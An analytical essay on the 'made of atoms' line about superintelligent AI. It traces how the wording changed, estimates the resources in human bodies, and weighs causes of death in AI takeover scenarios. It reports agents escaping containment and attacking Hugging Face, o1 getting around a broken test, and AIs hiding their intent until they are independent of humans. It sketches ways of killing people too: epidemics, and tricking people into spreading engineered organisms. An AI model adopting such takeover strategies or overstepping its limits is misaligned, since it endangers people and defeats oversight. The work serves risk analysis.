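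This is indifference in the everyday sense, and Billy Brown expected much the same of a superintelligence in 1999. Such indifference protects us only if the AI has no use for our matter or our surroundings. Ants are a poor example if the aim was to reassure people, since builders routinely destroy ants' nests without a thought.

Satirists have replaced the AI in the line with business. *The AiCopalypse*, a satire that was online by June 2026, has a section headed "The intelligence that does not hate you", in which humanity dies by way of a quarterly earnings call. The author writes that the machines won't murder us, but that we will be "invoiced for the privilege", take out a subscription, and give the experience four stars. The humour depends on the fact that a company, like the AI, can harm people whom nobody in it dislikes, because their welfare isn't part of what it is trying to maximise.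 The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had made the comparison seriously in 2017. He suggested that technologists in Silicon Valley find such AIs easy to imagine because they know how companies ignore the harm they do to others.

But unlike Yudkowsky's AI, a company needs living customers, so its L is high, at least for people with money. Governments can also fine it or close it down, so its C is high too. The satire works as a comment on indifference, but it doesn't address the second half of the line.

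People had a new, real case to consider after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment during a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, said in an interview that the agents had done many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons". For example, they had worked quite hard to get themselves better internet access because it might be useful later. The incident supports the general idea behind the atoms line, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, and it involved systems much weaker than a superintelligence. It doesn't show that an AI would use people's atoms, because the agents sought information and connections, which an agent can take without touching anybody's body.

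### Which changes matter

The table shows how the wording changed. The two halves of the sentence are in separate columns because writers have often used one without the other.

| Date | Place | Hate and love | Atoms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter | "does not hate you, nor does it love you" | "made out of atoms which it can use for something else" | The original |
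| 2013 | Barrat's book, on Goodreads | As in 2008 | As in 2008 | Nothing |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Absent | "conveniently located atoms" | A new sentence, with people as one resource among several |
| 2016 | Yudkowsky's challenge to Caplan | Denies hate only | The AI makes them into paperclips | Names the goal and adds the cost of leaving you alive |
| 2019 | Title of the book by Chivers | "The AI Does Not Hate You" | Absent | Love and atoms both gone |
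| 2021 | Retitled paperback, on Bookshare | As in 2008 | "made of atoms which it can use for something else" | "Out" gone |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME | "does not love you, nor does it hate you" | "made of atoms it can use for something else" | Love first, "and" for "but", "out" and "which" gone |
| 2025 | The Spectator | Absent | "made of atoms that it can use for something else" | Second half only |
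| 2025 | World of Weird Things | "doesn't hate us" | Ants instead | The AI has no use for us |
| 2026 | *The AiCopalypse* | "does not hate you" | Invoices instead | A business does the harm |

Most of the differences between the 2008 and 2023 versions are stylistic. "Made of" and "made out of" mean the same thing, and the order of love and hate changes only the emphasis.

Dropping "nor does it love you" is more serious, because that clause is the only part of the sentence that addresses whether the AI has a reason to spare you. It sounds less important than the denial of hate only because few people expect a machine to love them. If someone told you that a surgeon doesn't hate you and that other patients could use your two kidneys, you would not be alarmed, because you assume the surgeon also cares what happens to you. Likewise, a Friendly AI wouldn't hate you and could use your atoms just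 as well, so without the denial of love, the sentence is true of both the AI Yudkowsky feared and the one he wanted to build.

If a writer also drops the words about hate, as The Spectator did, the sentence no longer rules out any attitude the AI might have, and it could describe a predator. The Spectator's readers could still infer indifference from the word "irrelevant", but someone who saw only the second half on a poster or in a headline would have no reason to think the AI was indifferent.

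The 2016 version is more exact because it names paperclips. "Something else" leaves open whether the AI has a goal that more matter would help it achieve, and a paperclip maximizer clearly does. The 2016 version therefore supplies a premise that the original leaves out, which may be one reason Caplan could agree to it in a word. However, it makes a claim about only one imaginary machine.

Every version in the table that keeps the "something else" wording also keeps "can use". Yudkowsky used "can use" rather than the stronger "will use" even in his *TIME* essay, where he predicted with little hedging that everyone would die.

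## Would human bodies be worth taking?

The literal reading depends on how much an AI would gain from your atoms, and a few rough sums are enough to estimate that.

### What people contain

If the world's 8 billion people have an average mass of 50 kilograms, which allows for children, their total mass is 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and they would fit into a cube about 740 metres on each side. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so people make up about one part in 15 trillion of it.

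Most of the Earth is rock and iron, but an AI that builds molecular machines might want carbon in particular. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated how much carbon life on Earth contains. They found about 550 billion tonnes, according to *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, and plants hold about 450 billion of them. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* explains that, to estimate the carbon in animals, they assumed a body is 70 per cent water and half of the rest is carbon. On that assumption, a 50-kilogram person contains 7.5 kilograms of carbon, and humanity contains 60 million tonnes, about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in living things. The stems and trunks of trees hold about 315 billion tonnes, by the figures in *The Woody Planet*, more than 5,000 times as much as people. Limestone holds far more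 carbon than all living things combined.

Bodies also contain energy. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, used published analyses of four male bodies to estimate that a 66-kilogram man provides about 144,000 kilocalories as food, much less than a mammoth, horse or deer. Scaled down to a 50-kilogram body, his figure is about 4.6 × 10⁸ joules, roughly the energy in 14 litres of petrol. Four men are a small sample, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to affect the argument.

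All of humanity therefore contains about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ joules. To compare this with sunlight, one needs the fraction of the Sun's output that hits the Earth. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky, gives the Earth's radius *R* as 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance *d* from the Sun as 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The fraction is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius *d*:

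πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the Earth. In 21 seconds, the Earth receives as much energy as all human bodies contain. The Sun gives off that much in ten billionths of a second.

An AI with better technology might convert matter into energy completely instead of burning it. By Einstein's E = mc², 50 kilograms of matter is equivalent to 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, so converting a single body would yield more energy than burning all 8 billion. But only mass would matter, so a body would be worth no more than the same mass of gravel. The Sun, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us. Its mass is about 5 × 10¹⁸ times that of humanity.

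*The mother of all battles* cites an estimate by Elhacham and colleagues that people produce about their own body weight in man-made things every week. An AI that just kept our quarries and factories running would therefore get about as much material every week as it could get by taking everyone apart once.

### Why a tiny gain might be enough

These figures support an obvious objection to the literal reading. The gain from using human bodies is tiny, other matter is plentiful, and humans don't take apart everything they could use, such as library books that could be burned to heat houses.

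Soares replied to objections of this kind before he wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he quotes the atoms line and asks what an AI that was truly indifferent to people would do. He thinks it is a mistake to compare the energy in living things with the energy in the Sun, because the AI can harvest both. He thinks the relevant question is whether living things contain more energy than the AI would spend on extracting it.

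By that test, a body is worth taking. About 35 of its 50 kilograms are water, and boiling the water off takes roughly 9 × 10⁷ joules, a fifth of the energy the body contains. The AI could keep the rest, minus the energy it used to catch people. One of Soares's commenters objected that arguments about taking us apart for atoms depend on extremely efficient nanotechnology, which may be impossible. That is a reasonable doubt about Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, but an AI that wanted fuel wouldn't need nanotechnology, because it could burn bodies in a furnace.

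Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. It is roughly right for land, where most of the biomass is, but too high for the planet as a whole. If dry plant matter holds about 19 million joules per kilogram, everything alive contains about 2 × 10²² joules. That is nearly a day and a half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people account for 21 seconds of it.

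He argues that an AI would want even a small head start, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. An AI that launched its probes sooner would reach more of them. This is the strongest argument that the seconds matter. If an AI wants as many galaxies as possible and loses nothing it values by burning us, a 21-second head start is a reason to do it.

An AI might still leave us until late, because C in the inequality G > C + L includes whatever the same effort would have yielded elsewhere. A machine collecting people could instead be cutting down a forest, which is easier because trees don't flee. But machines that copy themselves would soon run out of easier material, so an AI that uses all of the Earth would eventually reach us. The machines would grow from the mass of humanity to the mass of the Earth in about six weeks if they doubled once a day,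 or in 44 years if they doubled once a year.

Pulling the whole Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules. An AI that ran only on the sunlight that reaches the Earth would need about 40 million years to collect that much, while one that had the Sun's entire output would need about a week. So an AI that wanted the whole planet would probably surround the Sun with collectors first. Soares remarks that the biosphere would then freeze, and that the AI "doesn't need to consume your personal biomass to kill you". But the AI could use the Earth's surface, where we live, much earlier.

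The remaining objection is that humans spare many things they could use. Soares replies that we haven't taken cows apart partly because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into anything more useful to us. If we learn to grow meat in laboratories, there may be far fewer cows. He similarly expects a capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He also points to horses, which survived the arrival of cars, in much smaller numbers, because some people enjoy having them around.

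He could have added that people have limited time. We leave much alone because using it isn't worth the time it would take, but lack of time would seldom stop an AI that could make more machines as needed.

But the example of horses also supports the other side. Most people never think about horses, which survive because a minority cares about them and looking after them costs society very little.

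### What it would cost to spare us

Leaving people alive also means keeping them supplied. A living person uses about 100 watts, which in 53 days equals all the chemical energy in a 50-kilogram body. So even for an AI that wants only energy, keeping a person alive would, over the years, use much more than it could get from the body.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares's post that it should have used numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or perhaps one in a trillion, and he called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thought the main drawback of sparing people was delay, because an AI that built as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat. He thought keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year.

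A month is over 100,000 times as long as the 21 seconds that our bodies are worth, but only about one part in 170 billion of the age of the universe. That helps show why an AI would lose so little in the long run from such a delay.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the discussion, later made similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. There are less burdensome options, such as keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil, or scanning their brains and running them as software.

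| What the AI does for people | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Lets the Earth keep its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Supplies 8 billion bodies with 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Expands slowly enough to keep the Earth liveable | Probably less than 10⁻⁹ of all it could ever reach |
| Keeps people only as software | Perhaps 10⁻¹² of all it could ever reach |

An AI would also need resources to guard against people, who might build a rival AI. But Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that guarding each person with several superintelligent police would not take many resources compared with feeding that person.

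Christiano concluded that so few resources were at stake that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, he wrote, and most societies would spend much more than that on things such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, and thought Soares had given no good reason to rule them all out.

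An AI might also have a reason to spare us even if it didn't care about us. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for our survival. Yudkowsky similarly suggested in 1999 that a superintelligence might spend an octillionth of its resources on us in case somebody was watching.

Soares answered that he was writing only about an AI with no concern for people. He agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doubted that this would save the humans who already exist. He suggested that people who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering, and that an AI that likes something about humans might likewise replace us with an improved version. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that survives as it gets smarter, is almost as hard as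 making it care properly.

This is a better answer than the point about energy, but it depends on what kind of concern the AI has for humans. Another commenter suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would feel no need to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing ones alone and have no reason to replace them with improved versions.

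### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight answers different opponents, the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They often argue that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky imagines a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that catches all its light, and calculates that the AI would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light by leaving a hole for the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77.18, which was the same fraction of his $170 billion. Arnault could send you $77 if he wanted to, Yudkowsky writes, but he won't do it just because he is rich.

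Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania exchange hot dog buns for hot dogs, which saves Freedonia one hour of work out of 26 and Sylvania five out of 50. But Ricardo's law only shows that both gain more by trading than by not trading. It doesn't imply that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land, or that what a worker makes will always pay for the worker's food. To keep our sunlight by trade, we would have to do more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could do itself, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd.

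Yudkowsky also defends the assumption that some superintelligence would want all of the Sun's output rather than stop at a few gigawatts. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. He points to o1, then OpenAI's latest model, which was supposed to break into a piece of software during a security test and steal a secret text. A fault in the test had kept the software from starting, so o1 looked around the network, found a way to start a new copy, and made that copy print out the text. Yudkowsky attributes this behavior to training AIs on hard problems, which a system that gives up easily doesn't solve.

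The episode shows that a system can pursue a modest goal persistently, since o1's task was to find one piece of text and it didn't go on to collect others. Yudkowsky's point about the solar panel is stronger, because it doesn't require every AI to be greedy. A lazy AI doesn't protect anyone if a competitor builds one that isn't lazy, or if, as he also suggests, the lazy AI finds it easiest to build a hard-working one to do its work.

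Yudkowsky's essay refutes the argument that an AI would spare us because the universe is large, but Christiano argued that in a large universe an AI would need to care about us only a little to spare us. Yudkowsky comes close to this point when he asks why you would need the solar system to be large at all if you could make an AI care about people, since 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive.

The reason is that the size determines how much the AI has to care. Let *f* be the fraction of its resources that the AI would lose by sparing us, and let *v* be the value it puts on our survival, as a fraction of the value it puts on everything it could do with all its resources. If every unit of resources is worth the same to it, the AI spares us when

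v > f.

A larger universe makes *f* smaller, so a smaller *v* is enough, but if *v* is zero, no universe is large enough. Yudkowsky is therefore right about an AI that doesn't care at all, though Christiano is also right that an AI that cares a little is a different case.

### What the AI would have to want

"A little" can be more than it sounds. If an AI could reach ten billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be ten galaxies. To give those up for us, the AI would have to value our survival more than anything it could make out of them.

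A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and can get a thousand points from a star. Killing all 8 billion of us would lose it as many points as it could get from 8 million stars, and the commenter thinks it would slow its expansion to avoid that. But ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each contain 10²¹ stars, and 8 million is only 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. If the delay lost it even a trillionth of the total, this AI would not accept it. It might still keep us in a shelter, since it would give up a star or two to avoid killing us.

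The outcome therefore depends on how much the AI values more resources when it already has a lot. If a second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first, it would spare us only if it valued us more than the galaxies it would lose by doing so. If each additional galaxy is worth much less than the one before, as each additional house is to a billionaire, it might spare us even if it cared about us only slightly, because the galaxies it gave up would be the ones it valued least.

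To expect that an AI would use us up, then, you have to assume that its goal keeps rewarding more resources, that the goal gives living people less weight than the resources the AI would lose by sparing them, and that nobody else will compensate the AI for the difference. The goal doesn't have to give people zero weight, though that would be enough to meet the second condition.

Slight concern would save us only if the AI cared about the people who actually exist and wanted them alive in a form they would accept. Greenblatt lists some ways even this could fail to save us. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a lot to it. Several AIs might be competing for resources, so that any that slowed down for our sake would lose a substantial share to the others. Or the AI might never get around to saving us, as people and organisations rarely get around to things that take little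 effort but are very low on their list.

Greenblatt thinks AIs that had taken over would be about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and that a small motivation would be about 20 per cent likely to fail for reasons like these. After some adjustments, including for AIs that care about us a lot, he puts the chance that their industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at about 15 per cent. The commenter with the stars accepted the general argument but put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, mostly because aliens might want us alive.

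## Is being used as material the main way an AI would kill people?

An AI could end up using every atom on Earth, including the ones in our bodies, without that being what killed us. People might already have starved when harvests failed, or died in an epidemic the AI started. A critic of the atoms line can therefore grant nearly everything Yudkowsky assumes, including that the AI is indifferent to us, kills everyone, and has a use for our atoms. But if most people would have died of something else before the AI used their bodies, the line doesn't explain their deaths.

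Christiano came close to this criticism in his 2023 reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He gave three reasons an AI might kill humanity, and thought each was more likely than an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" killing us for resources. He thought the most likely was a conflict between powerful AIs, each of which would have to expand fast or seize what people have to win. Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over, either by carrying out threats or because they had no other way to be sure that nobody would stop them. Or an AI might want something that happened to be bad for us, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

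These are motives rather than causes of death, and an AI at war might still burn bodies for fuel. Soares had suggested one cause of death, that an AI might enclose the Sun and leave us to freeze. Christiano thought it much more important, and more plausible, that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate first.

Journalists who ask how AI would kill us also get answers that don't involve using people as raw material. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and AIs that copy themselves and resist shutdown. This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would kill people, because several of these dangers involve people using AI as a weapon.

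Most of these answers, and Yudkowsky's, come down to four causes of death. An AI might kill people because they could switch it off or build a rival. Its industry might make the planet too hot or too poisonous to live on. It might take the land, food and sunlight that people need. Or it might use their bodies as material.

### People as a threat

This is the only case in which the AI has to want anyone dead. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real problem for the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to monitor them all forever while they tried to evade it.

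An AI would kill for this reason only if people could still threaten it and it could already manage without them. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain might destroy itself. Someone has to make the chips and keep the power stations running. Yudkowsky seems to agree. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, he is quoted as saying that an AI running in human data centres won't do anything that would make people switch it off, but will want to move to hardware of its own. The quotation is one of several that an AI extracted from the transcript and a LessWrong user called foyle posted.

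So the AI waits until it no longer needs us, and by then we may not be much of a threat. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* doubted that humans could compete with a superintelligence, since it would be far better than us at building the next one. The commenter thought it should worry more about whether its own successors would share its goals. Another suggested that the AI could destroy our technology instead of killing us, because eight billion people without technology wouldn't build a rival any time soon, but admitted that this might be just as bad for the majority, who depend on a global supply chain to stay alive.

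But an AI that only needs people to be harmless can stop killing once they are, and it might hardly notice subsistence farmers in remote places. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that an AI might do better by killing fewer people, for example to keep some human allies until it was secure.

### Waste heat

An AI could kill people without wanting them dead or having any use for their bodies, if its factories made the planet uninhabitable. Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans, but people would die long before that. School physics gives a rough idea of how much industry it would take to kill them.

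Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is

P = 4πR²σT⁴

where *R* is the Earth's radius, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and *T* is the temperature the Earth appears to have when seen from space. *T* is about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. It is lower than the temperature on the ground because most of the radiation escapes from high in the atmosphere. With these values, *P* comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which matches the sunlight the Earth absorbs. (It reflects the rest.)

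Suppose an AI's industry raised *T* by 20 degrees, to 275 kelvin. The power would have to rise by a factor of

(275 / 255)⁴ ≈ 1.35

so the industry would have to give off about 35 per cent as much heat as the Earth now gets from the Sun, or 4.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so this is roughly 2,000 times our present energy use.

If the ground warmed by the same 20 degrees, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to about 35 °C. Harvests would fail across most of the world, and in humid places people would die because sweating no longer cooled them. Some people might survive near the poles, in high mountains or in cooled shelters.

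Growing 2,000-fold takes 11 doublings. That would take about 260 years for an economy growing by 3 per cent a year, but only 11 years for an AI whose industry doubled every year. The oceans would then delay the warming somewhat, because heating just their top 100 metres by 20 degrees takes about 3 × 10²⁴ joules, or two years of the extra power.

The true threshold is probably lower, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. But the calculation doesn't apply to an AI that runs on sunlight falling on the ground, because most of that light turns into heat whether or not the AI uses it first. The extra power would have to come from a source such as nuclear fuel or collectors in space. The AI might also want to keep the planet cool, because computers work better when cold. Machines can tolerate much more heat than people, though, so an AI that kept the planet cool enough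 for its hardware wouldn't necessarily keep us alive.

### Land, food and sunlight

Yudkowsky told Williamson that most humans bear orangutans no ill will and would like them to thrive, "but we've got to have our palm oil plantations". The orangutans die because plantations replace their forest, not because anyone uses their bodies as material. The people in this example would rather the orangutans lived, but that mild preference does little to protect them.

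An AI can take land slowly. It could buy farmland over several decades, or outbid people for water and electricity, without anyone having to die at any particular time. The future Bostrom described to Miles, in which digital minds work for less than a human needs to live on, is a nonviolent version of this.

Sunlight is different because an AI could cut it off without landing any machines on Earth. A commenter on Soares's post doubted that there was enough material to enclose the Sun, and another replied that the inner planets besides Earth would be enough. The second commenter was right, since Mercury, Venus and Mars together could make a shell between two and three centimetres thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

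Soares expects that the biosphere would then freeze, but it might not. Unless the AI stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere, a shell that absorbed all the Sun's light would re-emit it as infrared, and about as much power as before would reach the Earth. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay about sunlight, writing that the Earth would need some sunlight "not transformed to infrared". Plants can't grow on the shell's infrared, so most people would starve in the dark on a planet that was chilly rather than frozen. Anyone with a nuclear reactor and lamps could keep growing food for as long as the AI left them alone.

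### Bodies as material

An AI can only kill people by using their bodies as material if they are still alive when its machines reach them. The machines would therefore have to be able to take apart almost anything they meet, and to spread over the whole Earth before people starve, overheat or fight back. If they did, there would probably be no survivors, because the machines could take apart shelters too.

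Soares's commenters argued about whether anything could spread so fast. One thought that "green goo", engineered organisms that would overrun the planet, would take decades or even centuries to spread because of oceans, mountains, bad weather, and humans with herbicides and napalm. Another replied that an AI could scatter the seeds from a plane, or mail them to someone and trick that person into sprinkling them. This commenter added that the AI could also release several deadly epidemics and diseases that attacked every crop.

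The reply makes it more believable that the goo would succeed, but it also supports the criticism of the atoms line. If an AI releases epidemics and crop diseases to help the goo spread, most people would die of disease or famine while the goo is still growing.

| Cause of death | Does the AI aim to kill? | How fast must it be? | Who might survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a threat | Yes | Fast enough that people can't respond | People who can't build or switch off an AI |
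| By-products of industry | No | Years will do, if nobody can stop the growth | People in cold places or shelters |
| Loss of land, food and sunlight | No | Any speed | People with their own supplies, for a time |
| Use of bodies as material | No | Weeks, or something else kills people first | Probably nobody |

### What Yudkowsky and Soares expect

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that using us as material is the only way an AI would kill us. According to Spoken Goods' *Modern Wisdom*, a summary of the Williamson interview, Yudkowsky said an AI might drive us extinct as a side effect of whatever it was trying to do, because our atoms were useful, or because we might be a threat. In another summary, by Shortform (2025), he explains that the AI could use our atoms for energy or carbon, and that we could threaten it with nuclear weapons or by building a rival superintelligence.

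Soares put more weight on side effects when he spoke to Spencer Greenberg the same month, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said an AI with strange goals could get more of what it wanted by collecting more sunlight and running more computers, and that we would die "just like ants dying under skyscrapers". Builders want the ground and have no use for the ants, so the comparison fits the loss of land much better than the literal reading of the atoms line.

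The 2025 book also seems to give several causes of death. Mindplex's review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, reports the authors' view that waste heat or industrial by-products alone would make the Earth uninhabitable. But in the reviewer's retelling of the book's story, self-replicating nanobots turn the Earth's living matter into computers. The Spectator's retelling attributes most of the deaths to failing crops and rising heat.

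None of these accounts ranks the causes. The closest is a page in the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". But they are comparing this with the AI keeping some people alive, not with other ways to die. An AI that consumes the Earth could kill us with its heat, by taking our fields, or by using our bodies as material.

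In his 2023 post, Soares first gave the AI's need for energy as a reason it would kill people, then added the threat people pose to it. He called the answer "overdetermined", meaning that any one of the reasons would be enough. If he is right, which reason comes first matters little to our chances of survival, but it does affect whether the atoms line is a good description, because the line mentions only one.

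### A motive or a cause of death?

The line can be defended as an account of the AI's motive rather than of the order of events. "Atoms" then stands for everything people live on, including soil, water, air and fuel. If a developer clears a wood to build houses and a bulldozer kills the badgers there, "the developer wanted the land" is still a good explanation of why they died.

The line's reasoning fits well when the AI takes our fields or our sunlight, because it has a use for the same things we need. It also fits fairly well if waste heat kills us, because the heat comes from energy the AI uses for something else.

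However, taken literally, the line doesn't cover an AI that kills people because they are a threat, for example because they might build a rival superintelligence. Such an AI would have the same reason to kill them if their bodies were made of something worthless. Only the broad reading covers this case, and that reading doesn't depend on people's atoms being useful.

The defence also fits Yudkowsky's later statements better than his original one. In the 2008 chapter, the AI kills people by taking the matter they are made of, before hunger or disease could.

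The objection that we would die of something else first is correct for most of the scenarios people now discuss, including the ones about orangutans and skyscrapers, but not for the one Yudkowsky wrote the line about.

### Speed and opposition

These scenarios differ mostly in speed. Suppose machines could use up all the living matter on Earth in three weeks. That matter contains about 2 × 10²² joules, so releasing all of that energy as heat over three weeks would produce about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ watts. This is only a quarter of the extra power in the waste-heat calculation, and three weeks is far too short to warm the seas. Most adults can live for about three weeks without food if they have water. In this case the literal reading could be correct for a large part of humanity.

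Suppose the AI's machines double only once a year. If they start by using as much energy as humanity does now, they give off enough heat to raise *T* by 20 degrees after 11 years. If they start with the same mass as all human bodies, they need 44 years to match the mass of the Earth. An AI like this would cover the farmland and overheat the planet long before it ran short enough of other material to turn to human bodies. It might still use the bodies eventually, but the people would already be dead, perhaps for a long time.

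Opposition also matters, because an AI that people can still stop has to deal with them before it can do much else. Soares told Christiano that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected they disagreed about this because they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to get a decisive advantage. If one AI gets far ahead quickly, as Soares expects, any fight is short and the AI can then start using the Earth. If several AIs stay roughly level, as in the conflict Christiano thought most likely, people may die because one side urgently needs their power stations.

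Conflict between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect us. One commenter in the discussion expected AIs to form competing groups, but thought these groups would very likely cooperate to take power from humans. The commenter pointed out that the European colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered most of the places they went.

The same commenter guessed that going from an AI with general human abilities to a superintelligence would take less than six months, and that getting from there to nanotechnology would probably take closer to one year than ten, and possibly only a month. If the longer guess is right, a superintelligence would have to rely on ordinary factories, viruses and persuasion for a year or more. For the literal reading to be correct, it would have to leave most people alive through that period and then take their bodies. It might wait because it still needed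 human workers, or to avoid a war it could lose, but it could equally well kill people as soon as it could do without them.

### Those who expect survivors

Many people who worry about AI takeovers don't expect everyone to die in one. Greenblatt estimates, in the Redwood Research notes, that a takeover by misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals seriously conflict with what their developers intended) would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He divides the deaths among three causes:

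| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30 per cent of people on average | 15 per cent |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25 per cent of people on average | 5 per cent |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | An 8 per cent chance of many deaths | 4 per cent |

He gives no separate figure for bodies used as material, which he includes in industrial expansion along with boiling the oceans and killing people who are slightly in the way. On his figures, the chance that an AI wipes us out by using us as material is therefore at most 15 per cent, and probably much less. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also changed his mind in the 2023 discussion, lowering his estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people from 50 per cent to about 20.

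The table also helps explain why someone who expects survivors may doubt the atoms line in particular. Greenblatt thinks that a very slight concern for humans could be enough to stop an AI from killing them through industrial expansion, since it would give up so little by sparing them. But he doesn't think that would save many people during the takeover itself. The AI's whole future depends on whether the takeover succeeds, so it would have to care about us a great deal to accept even a small extra risk of failure. If AIs turn out to care about us slightly, they are therefore more likely to kill people as threats than as material.

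For similar reasons, we should expect more deaths if the AI is only just strong enough to take over. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing more people. Failed attempts could also kill many people, as could a large number of separate rogue AIs if even one of them stood to gain from a pandemic. A superintelligence as far ahead of us as the one in the 2008 chapter would have less need to kill people to win, although it would also be best able to use our atoms.

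Soares doubts that an AI's slight concern for humans would save the people who already exist, and he gave Greenberg the example of wolves. Humans cared about wolves a little, but they cared more about something that wasn't quite a wolf, so they bred dogs. Greenblatt partly agrees, because he counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent. But wolves still exist, and he thinks such changes would account for only a small fraction of the deaths.

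In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such discussions to philosophical games on the deck of the *Titanic*. Christiano and Greenblatt don't think the number of survivors should much affect what anyone does now, either. Christiano writes that a chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Greenblatt points out that the survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of their future.

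## Does the line help or hurt the case it is used for?

Most people who quote the atoms line want to convince somebody that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and care less about what would happen to the bodies. Even if the line gets that detail wrong, it can still lead people to take the danger seriously, so one can also judge it by whether it makes the danger easier to believe in.

Yudkowsky meant the line to correct a mistake people pick up from films, where machines kill people because the two are enemies. He accepts that the AI doesn't hate you but denies that this makes you safe.

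Some people who know how AI works still picture the danger as a villain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the idea that AIs will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another answered that the most pressing risk was evil corporations, not "evil AI destroying humanity". Field thinks public discussion is partly to blame, because it often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concerns, such as *The Terminator*. For readers like these, the useful part of the line is "The AI does not hate you", which Chivers took for his title.

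### Ants and gorillas

People use at least two other images to make the same point. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes ants that want to build colonies where humans want to build a suburb. The humans have bulldozers, so the ants die, though nobody hates them. The other image is of gorillas, which are much stronger than we are but whose survival now depends mostly on what people do.

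Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, call the reasoning behind the gorilla image the "second species argument". In this argument, humans dominate other animals because they think and cooperate better, and AI will dominate humans because it will in effect be a species that does both better than they do.

| Image | Why the stronger side acts | How it gets its way | What kills the weaker side |
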